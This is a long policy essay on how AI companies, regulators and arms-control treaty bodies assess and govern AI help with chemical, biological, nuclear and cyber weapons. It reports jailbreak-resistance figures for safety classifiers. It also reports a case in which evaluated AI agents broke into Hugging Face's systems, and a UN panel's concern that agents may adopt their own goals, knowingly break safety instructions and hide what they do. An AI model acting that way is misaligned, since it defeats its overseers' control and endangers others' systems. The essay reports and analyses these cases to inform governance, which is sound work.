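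The starting point for comparing models matters because small increases add up. Suppose that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth compared with the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the chance is about two and a half times what it was. Comparing every model with the same starting point reveals this accumulated increase, which a comparison with last year's models would conceal.

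However, a company can still use the moving comparison when it decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if they all argue this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve any risk report in which this argument plays a major role.

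Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it divided its safety policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The same collective action problem led Boulanin and colleagues to ask for government standards.

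### How much help is "significant"?

None of the three companies attaches a number to "significantly", "meaningful" or "uplift". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has also acknowledged that such thresholds are hard to formulate.

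Anthropic defines some of the other terms more exactly in footnotes. A well-resourced team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the scarce specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and a catastrophic new weapon would do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These definitions don't specify how much the model has to contribute.

Anthropic once set numerical thresholds for how much a model could help someone plan a biological weapon. Its 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4 treated a fivefold improvement in planning as a significant additional risk and an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. In the trial described earlier, participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic decided that this was too close to these thresholds to be reassuring and switched on stronger safeguards. The trial could not have shown a fivefold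 improvement, because the comparison group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished, and the company took precautions while the level of risk was still uncertain.

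Precaution works tolerably well inside a company, although the safeguards block some biologists' harmless questions. It is less effective at convincing others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to do so, but it concedes that the case was weak because Anthropic itself was uncertain.

Nuclear inspectors avoid part of this difficulty by using an agreed figure of eight kilograms of plutonium, even though it does not mark an exact boundary between safety and danger. AI companies and governments could likewise agree on a set of laboratory tasks and on how much a model must raise novices' success at them to trigger safeguards. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and they would have to revise the tasks as models improved, but two companies with the same result could no longer reach opposite conclusions about whether safeguards were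 needed.

### What safeguards achieve

The most common safeguard against weapons-related questions is a classifier, a second AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested an early version in 2025 with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The classifier cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required almost a quarter more computing power. In a public contest soon afterwards, four people got past every stage of the defences, so determined attackers could still succeed even if most attempts failed.

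Nuclear weapons pose a special problem for testing because much of the dangerous knowledge is secret, and a company cannot lawfully keep a list of secrets to check its model's answers against. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation. The agency's specialists drew up indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or history, in a form that Anthropic's staff could use. Anthropic then used the indicators to train a classifier.

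Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on a few hundred artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news, and a further check had to clear them. A small test would probably miss a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, but that rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in ten million harmless conversations.

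The classifier is one of the clearest examples of collaboration between weapons specialists and AI developers, as neither could have built it without the other. It required both the NNSA's knowledge of which questions were worrying and Anthropic's ability to recognise them among millions of others. A company in a country without nuclear weapons has no equivalent agency to work with. Anthropic said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, but a classifier that runs on a company's servers offers no protection once a model's weights are public.

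For open-weight models, developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled its failure rate, but the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. Attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot could not remove those skills without making the model much less useful. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. Still, the omission affects every copy of the model, while a filter on Moonshot's servers would not affect copies run elsewhere.

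Companies also have to protect the weights of closed models from theft. For its CBRN and cyber levels, Google DeepMind recommends security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with a CBRN weapon are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That seems right about amateurs, but a government might steal a model for other reasons and then lose control of its copy. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, it is not currently possible to secure models against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

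### Who sees the results

The company that built a model has the most information about it. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report violations of its risk policy. Its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review when a report both covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and omits from its public version information essential for judging the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism. Anthropic's independent trust can also request an outside review of any report, public or private.

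AI developers share some information about their testing with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on common standards and exchange safety information. In private talks with Boulanin and colleagues, company representatives called it the most useful place for this. The forum has also had some contact with people working on arms control. UNODA records that the forum's director, Chris Meserole, spoke in October 2024 at an event held alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. But the forum's public briefs describe its members' methods only in general terms, and an industry group can't replace outside checks on its members.

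National AI institutes can examine the models themselves. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, and in December the AI Security Institute published its own results for the model. Such access still depends largely on the company's consent. Google DeepMind, for example, says only that it "aims" to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

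Companies publish reports with a new model or, at Anthropic, every three to six months. These reports can be long and frank. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its own estimates of harm from CBRN weapons "highly uncertain" for lack of historical and empirical data. But readers usually cannot verify the tests. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new lower threshold and stronger security but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

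Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make nerve agents would be a partial guide to making them, and an account of how a filter works would help people get round it. Published questions can also end up in the next model's training data and make the test useless. But secrecy kept for these reasons can also hide a poor test, and a company that wants to sell a model has an incentive not to test it too thoroughly.

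McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote the STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It includes a three-page reporting template. Under the standard, a company should explain which threat a test concerns, how specialists wrote and marked the test, and what tools the model had. The company should also report the scores of the model and of human experts or novices, and explain how the result affected its decisions about the model.

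Very little of that would help an attacker. A report might state that the test had 200 questions, that specialists averaged 40%, that the model scored 70% with its safeguards off, and that the company had decided beforehand to restrict any model scoring above 50%. Readers could then check whether the company had kept to its own rule, without learning anything about nerve agents. To judge whether the questions were any good, someone with the right expertise, and in nuclear matters a security clearance, has to read them in private, much as a nuclear inspector sees confidential records and publishes only a conclusion.

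Independent researchers could do more testing than they do now. Boulanin and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often make it risky or practically impossible for outsiders to test a model by attacking it. A promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules would place little burden on companies.

### The G7 code and European law

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's eleven recommendations include identifying and reducing risks throughout a model's life, reporting the model's abilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting the model against theft. Boulanin and colleagues consider the code a valuable baseline for good practice but too general to help a company decide which risks to test for first or how to test for them.

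The EU's AI Act goes further. It obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply and requires signatories to examine, among other risks, whether their models could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Although the Act excludes military AI, these obligations cover weapons-related risks because they apply to civilian products that somebody might misuse.

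In November 2025 Boulanin and colleagues described the code as voluntary, with no financial penalty for ignoring it. It is still voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding, and a company that does not sign the code must show another way that it meets them. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

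Companies can still choose most of the thresholds in their safety frameworks, but in Europe they now have to defend them to a regulator, the European Commission. The Commission needs enough specialists to judge the quality of biology tests, and it will probably have to borrow some from national institutes. California and New York have also passed laws that require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

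### Small firms

Boulanin and colleagues found that large American firms could afford biologists and chemists to examine their models, while small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of Europe's AI industry, had little or no money for such work. The smaller firms asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple procedures for screening customers. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that governments build public testing facilities for them.

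Most small firms do not need to test for biological weapons. A firm that uses a large company's model over the internet also gets that company's safeguards. A firm that adapts an open-weight model may weaken its safeguards without noticing, and a public institute could offer an inexpensive test before and after the change. The start-ups in Lyon and Ghent had a different problem, because their software for following cattle or cyclists might be useful on an attack drone but would not come near any threshold in the large companies' frameworks. For such firms, a page of questions about customers and possible adaptations would be more useful than a test of the model's knowledge of virology.

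Anthropic also wants regulators to avoid placing unnecessary burdens on small developers, and suggests that one safety analysis could cover a category of models. That would save money, but someone would have to check that each new model belonged to the category.

### Surveillance and targeting

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about dual-use AI has concentrated on the wrong weapons. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal. They consider AI help with CBRN weapons largely hypothetical, whereas armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where errors kill civilians. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal data, which can help anyone who obtains a model find and follow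 people. Military systems built on these models also inherit their security flaws. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI and personal data may have to be kept separate from commercial models.

OpenAI's five criteria can exclude targeting systems without anyone deciding that they are harmless. A targeting system might meet the criterion of severity, because it could contribute to thousands of deaths over a long war. But it would probably fail the criterion of newness, because armies already chose targets with the tools of 2021, and perhaps the criterion of immediacy, because the deaths would come over months of separate strikes. Anthropic's policy comes a little closer to covering targeting. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development, but for now the company tests only whether models can automate AI research.

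Defenders of the CBRN focus can reply that a pandemic could kill millions, so even a small chance deserves attention. Agreement is also easier to reach on CBRN, because nearly every government condemns biological terrorism and a company can refuse to help any customer with it. Surveillance and targeting, however, have lawful military uses that many governments want. A strike's legality depends on the army's data, orders and checks, which no test of the model alone would reveal. Contracts and humanitarian law are better suited to that question, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a contract may achieve little when the customer is a government.

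The replies justify testing for CBRN weapons, but not limiting tests to them. Companies could also measure how well a model identifies where a photograph was taken, links scattered details to a named person or picks out vehicles in aerial images. Publishing the results would show governments and the public what a commercial product can add to a surveillance system, though it would not settle which armies may use the model. In 2024 Hickey already listed surveillance and target recognition among the military uses that states were trying out.

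Completely separating military and commercial AI looks much less feasible, since any army can adapt an open-weight model. Removing personal data before training is more realistic. Like Moonshot's removal of hacking material, it would affect every copy, including those that armies download. However, an army with its own files on the people it seeks could put much of the data back.

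## Cooperation between treaty bodies, UN agencies and AI institutes

Companies usually keep what they learn from testing a model to themselves or share it with one government's AI institute. If a tester finds that a new model can describe a workable way to make a nerve agent using only chemicals not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, the company can restrict its own model. But customs officers will not know to watch for these chemicals, other developers will not know to test for the same route, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) will not know that the schedules have a gap.

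Connecting the institutions would mean deciding who passes on such a finding, to whom and under what authority. In principle, the company could tell its country's AI institute, which could tell the national authority, the office through which each member of the convention deals with the OPCW. That office could then tell the OPCW. In most countries, no rule requires any of these steps. Even a well-known gap can take a long time to close. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the convention's members took twenty months to agree to add such agents to Schedule 1.

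### The OPCW's expert group

Among the treaty bodies, the OPCW has done the most detailed work on AI. In October 2024 it and Morocco held a conference on AI that drew 190 people from 46 member states. Fifteen experts from universities, technology and chemical companies, and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board then met throughout 2025 as a temporary working group. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted a meeting in Shanghai. Governments that agree on little else about AI were evidently willing to support a narrow technical study.

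The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains sixteen recommendations, several of which would connect the OPCW with civilian developers. The group wants its staff to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that let anyone in without checking who they are, and to warn these companies about the risks. It also proposes partnerships with AI developers and scientific journals, and a list of warning signs that would help national authorities recognise misuse. Suggested signs include:

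- someone acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis platform
- sensitive questions sent through an anonymised connection
- rapid development of new precursors, the ingredients of a chemical weapon.

A national authority might discover the purchases itself, but normally only the company running the platform can see the questions. The warning signs would therefore be of limited use unless companies reported them, and none of the sixteen recommendations would require them to.

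Much of the rest concerns AI as a tool for the OPCW. Software could turn old and new declarations into searchable text, translate them and point out inconsistencies, with a person checking the results. The group also suggests using AI to look for unknown routes to chemical weapons, particularly ones that avoid controlled chemicals. The OPCW might then find the nerve-agent route itself instead of waiting for a company to report it. But a list of new routes could also help someone make these weapons, so it would need stricter protection than most of the company trade secrets that the OPCW has long experience of handling.

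### AI and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no scientific advisory board. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) held a trial of one in Trieste. According to IAP, 38 experts from 32 countries discussed AI as if they were advising the convention's members, and stressed the need to keep AI's effects on biology under continuous review. The meeting showed that such a board could do useful work, but only governments can create a permanent one.

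A Biological Weapons Convention working group has been negotiating since 2023 on issues including verification, transparency and aid. It was supposed to finish in December 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that it failed to agree on a final report. A further session in February 2026 made only modest progress.

In August 2026 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the ninth session of the BWC Working Group by pointing to recent reports of AI designing viruses unknown in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates then refused in the formal meeting to accept some wording they had already agreed on in private. The chair remarked that diplomats "are paid to find language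 that can be accepted for everybody", and adjourned early. Small groups made better progress later in the week, and by the end delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft.

Under the draft, a scientific review group would report to the members every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects, presumably including AI. But everything agreed so far is provisional, and any one government can block the text. The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Italy's departing ambassador, who presided over the conference that created the working group, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". If the members agree, the chair hopes their 2027 review conference can put the decisions into effect at once, rather than leave them until the next one in 2032.

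### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising because the United States had rejected the convention's inspection protocol in 2001. He did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

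By August 2026, eleven months after the speech, the proposal did not seem to have become part of the main negotiations in the forum that would have to adopt it. The daily CBW Events reports on that month's session mention no American text about it. They record that the United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification and wanted to remove a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct. American officials may have pursued the idea elsewhere.

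AI could help with verification. Working in many languages, it could compare laboratories' yearly reports with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images much faster than a few officials can. But most of its alarms could be false. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories could do forbidden work and ten of them do. A system that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of honest laboratories would produce nine correct alarms and about a hundred false ones. Someone would have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which alarms were correct, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

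### Nuclear, terrorist and cyber threats

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly treats AI as a tool. It has been developing software that helps inspectors review surveillance footage. In December 2025 it held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy, where the electricity needs of data centres were a major subject. Its specialists could tell an AI institute whether a model's answer about reprocessing plutonium was dangerous. But the agency's mandate concerns nuclear material and technology, and it has no authority to examine an AI company.

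The committee that oversees Security Council resolution 1540 has a more useful mandate, which runs until November 2032. Because the resolution is about non-state groups, it already applies to civilian laboratories and exporters. In 2016 the Council also called on governments to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. The committee could therefore ask each government, without waiting for a new resolution, whether its laws cover AI models that help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. However, the committee consists of all fifteen members of the Security Council and decides by consensus, so a single member, such as Russia or the United States, could block the question.

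In July 2025, governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to address cyberattacks, the Global Mechanism on security in the use of information and communication technologies (ICT). It began work in 2026 and has thematic groups as well as plenary meetings. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the General Assembly ask the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) to help member states examine AI in those groups.

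The forum also inherited a directory in which more than a hundred governments list officials to contact about a serious cyber incident. It might have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's message went unnoticed in an inbox for tips from the public. But the directory is for governments, so OpenAI would first have had to tell an American agency, which could then have called the listed official in Canberra.

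### The network of AI institutes

National AI institutes have the access and technical staff that the treaty bodies lack. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The founders did not include China or any Latin American country.

The members have tested models together to see whether different institutes get the same results. In one exercise, published in June 2025, they tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili, and found that the safeguards were generally somewhat weaker than in English. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English may therefore give more help in another language, and an institute in London could easily miss this.

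In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its work fairly well, since its members compare methods. They have no common duty to tell one another or the OPCW about a dangerous model.

### First results from the UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel on AI began work on 3 March 2026, when its forty members elected two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. On weapons, it reported that AI is gradually lowering the skill needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the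 risk remains poorly understood.

In September the panel published its first brief on a single subject. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, Bengio names three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not want, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. All three had come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

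The panel suggested that AI safety might now concern "collective security" and not only how companies govern themselves, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The phrase is striking because the panel is not allowed to study military AI. It published the brief within months of the incident, far faster than treaty conferences usually work.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The main result was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Its recurring themes were human rights, children, and unequal access to AI, skills and computing power. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027. The attendance shows broad government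 interest in discussing AI, but the Dialogue has not yet produced a procedure for warning anyone about a dangerous model.

### A joint working group for four treaties

Boulanin and colleagues propose a joint working group through which UNODA and other UN bodies would coordinate work on AI under the CWC, the BWC, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The group could be made up of officials or of member states, and these two forms would face very different obstacles.

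Officials could begin cooperating almost immediately, since their existing mandates let them exchange information and invite one another's experts. The OPCW's AI group, for example, had AI in nuclear verification on its agenda in September 2025. The IAEA, the OPCW, Interpol and several UN offices already cooperate on terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. A negotiating group of member states would need approval under all four treaties, whose memberships differ. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT, and Israel has signed but not ratified the CWC. Agreement across the four treaties would probably be slow, since BWC delegates alone have spent part of a day debating whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years.

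Expertise would be uneven even among officials. The OPCW has laboratories, inspectors and a scientific board. The BWC and CCW have small support units, and the NPT has no secretariat of its own, although the IAEA could supply nuclear specialists. None of them has many people who can test an AI model, so the group would need to borrow staff from the AI institutes. Borrowing staff would cost little compared with creating a new agency, but the UN was cutting posts in 2026 and the money would have to come from voluntary contributions.

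Such a group could not share everything, because the OPCW and IAEA must protect their members' confidential information and nuclear-weapon states will not show classified test questions to an international group of officials. But much of the useful information is less sensitive. In the nerve-agent case, the group could warn developers that models had begun to suggest synthesis routes outside the schedules and tell them what kind of test would reveal this, while only a few cleared chemists at the OPCW had access to the route itself.

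### Peace and security on the panel's agenda

Boulanin and colleagues also want the scientific panel to keep AI's effects on international peace and security as a standing agenda item. The panel's mandate allows about half of this. Its July report excludes military AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemistry and biology in the military domain, but it lists malicious use by non-state groups among the gaps in the evidence.

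The panel may therefore ask whether a model could help a terrorist group make a nerve agent, but not whether it could help an army do so, even though the model might give both the same answer. It may also study accidents, as it did in the Hugging Face case. The panel could have a standing item on terrorism, crime and accidents without a new decision by governments, but the General Assembly would have to change the panel's terms to add state weapons programmes.

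According to the UN, the members' backgrounds are in AI and its applications, safety, policy, ethics and social impact. The list doesn't include weapons expertise, so the panel would have to consult specialists at the OPCW or elsewhere. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These ties don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the panel's assessment of OpenAI's incident was critical. But the panel will need governments' trust if it reports on weapons risks, and regular UN funding would protect that trust better than declarations of interest alone.

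The panel also cannot require companies to share their test results, and it could hardly cite the details of any confidential results a company chose to share in a public report. It is better suited to judging whether published evidence supports a general claim, such as that AI helps novices in the laboratory, than to warning about a particular model.

### Shared testing for poorer states

Many governments cannot afford an AI institute. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, help countries pool staff and equipment for testing. The ITU already works on technical standards and holds a yearly AI summit, so this would fit its mandate reasonably well. But it has no specialists in chemical or nuclear weapons, so it would have to borrow them from UNODA, the IAEA and the OPCW.

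The richer members would have to pay. In its statement to the Global Dialogue, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress to back up governments' commitments. A cheaper way to begin is the "twinning" that the OPCW's experts recommend, in which a country with advanced AI skills trains and advises one that is still building them.

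Poorer countries can also contribute to testing AI models. Kenyan testers can judge a model's answers in Kiswahili better than a laboratory in California can, and the joint exercise of 2025 suggests that such tests find real weaknesses. A shared centre could specialise in languages the large institutes neglect and in the AI systems its members buy.

Secrecy would limit what the centre could test. It could download open-weight models without permission, but for unreleased models it would depend on companies that are reluctant to show them even to friendly governments. For weapons-related questions, the OPCW's designated laboratories offer a precedent. More than twenty laboratories, including some in China and Russia, must keep passing proficiency tests to analyse samples from inspections. The centre could likewise prove its competence on harmless test questions before receiving a small number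 of sensitive ones. This would take years, and a leak would do more damage than one bad chemical analysis, because anyone could copy the questions.

### Certifying countries' oversight

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a government had suitable rules and enforced them. Member states would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

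The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and large markets can restrict airlines from countries that fall below its standards. In May 2021 the United States judged that Mexico's supervision did not meet them and barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes. It lifted the restriction in September 2023, after Mexico improved its supervision. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

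No existing body has a mandate to certify countries' oversight of AI, but a group of countries could create one without the UN, just as the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Certification would cover only civilian AI, but it could still require governments to have rules on misuse. If France were certified, for instance, it might have to make a start-up in Lyon check how easily someone could adapt its cattle-tracking model for misuse before publishing it.

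Certification protects secrets better than the other proposals. An auditor needs to know that a country's regulator has competent staff, sees companies' test results and acts on them, but does not need to read the questions in a test about nerve agents. However, outsiders must trust the regulator's judgement, and a government may be lenient with a company on which its economy depends.

The main weakness of this scheme is that the ban would be hard to enforce. Officials can inspect an aircraft when it lands, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished product which country's AI helped to design it, and open-weight models cross borders without passing through customs. Countries enforcing the ban would also lose a lot if they applied it to the most important countries. The scientific panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers,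 and China has 15%. If either refused an audit, other countries would have to waive their own rule or give up much of the world's best AI. They would lose much less by banning a small country that failed an audit, and many developing countries would probably see the scheme as another export control regime written by rich countries.

### Who wants a UN role

The United States is the strongest opponent of global AI governance. On 24 September 2025, the day after Trump's speech about the BWC, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This need not rule out technical cooperation, since the United States also helped pay for the OPCW's study that year. American officials seem more willing to support narrow expert work than a UN body with authority over companies.

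The largest AI companies likewise prefer light regulation by national governments. In private discussions with Boulanin and colleagues, they accepted that international coordination could close loopholes, but doubted that a UN process would be flexible or fast enough. Academics and campaigners suspected that the companies also wanted to avoid the cost and loss of freedom. Both explanations are plausible. The record of the BWC and CCW talks supports the companies' doubts about speed, and a company has more reason to trust one national institute with its secrets than an organisation with 193 members.

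Many developing countries want the UN involved because it gives them a voice. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 such countries, took part in the talks that shaped the scientific panel. One of its negotiators, Tony Oweke, later argued in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Boulanin and colleagues found that AI practitioners from countries with little AI industry were more favourable to international rules, often because they saw no other way to correct harms that fall mainly on the Global South. China supports a UN role too, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai, but this does not make American officials more supportive of international bodies.

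Some of these governments might accept a division of labour in which national institutes keep the models and the raw results, while UN and treaty bodies receive conclusions and warnings. But the Kenyan or Chinese government may not believe an American institute's reassuring report on an American model. Joint tests by several institutes would make such reports more convincing, particularly if some of the institutes came from countries with no AI company to protect.

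### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also begun to deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI.

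The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. In November 2024, both governments had made a narrower commitment in writing that each could quote to the other, agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

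The incident channel could be more useful than a general promise, because it addresses accidents that neither government wants. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, Washington could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel only works if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak with his American counterpart.

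The American government would also need to know about the break-in. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to find the breach and report it. A hotline between capitals cannot make up for such a delay, so each country would have to require its companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly. The Chinese government would then want evidence that the explanation was true. It would already have records of the intrusion from its own computers, so the company could hand over a log of what the agent did on them without revealing the model.
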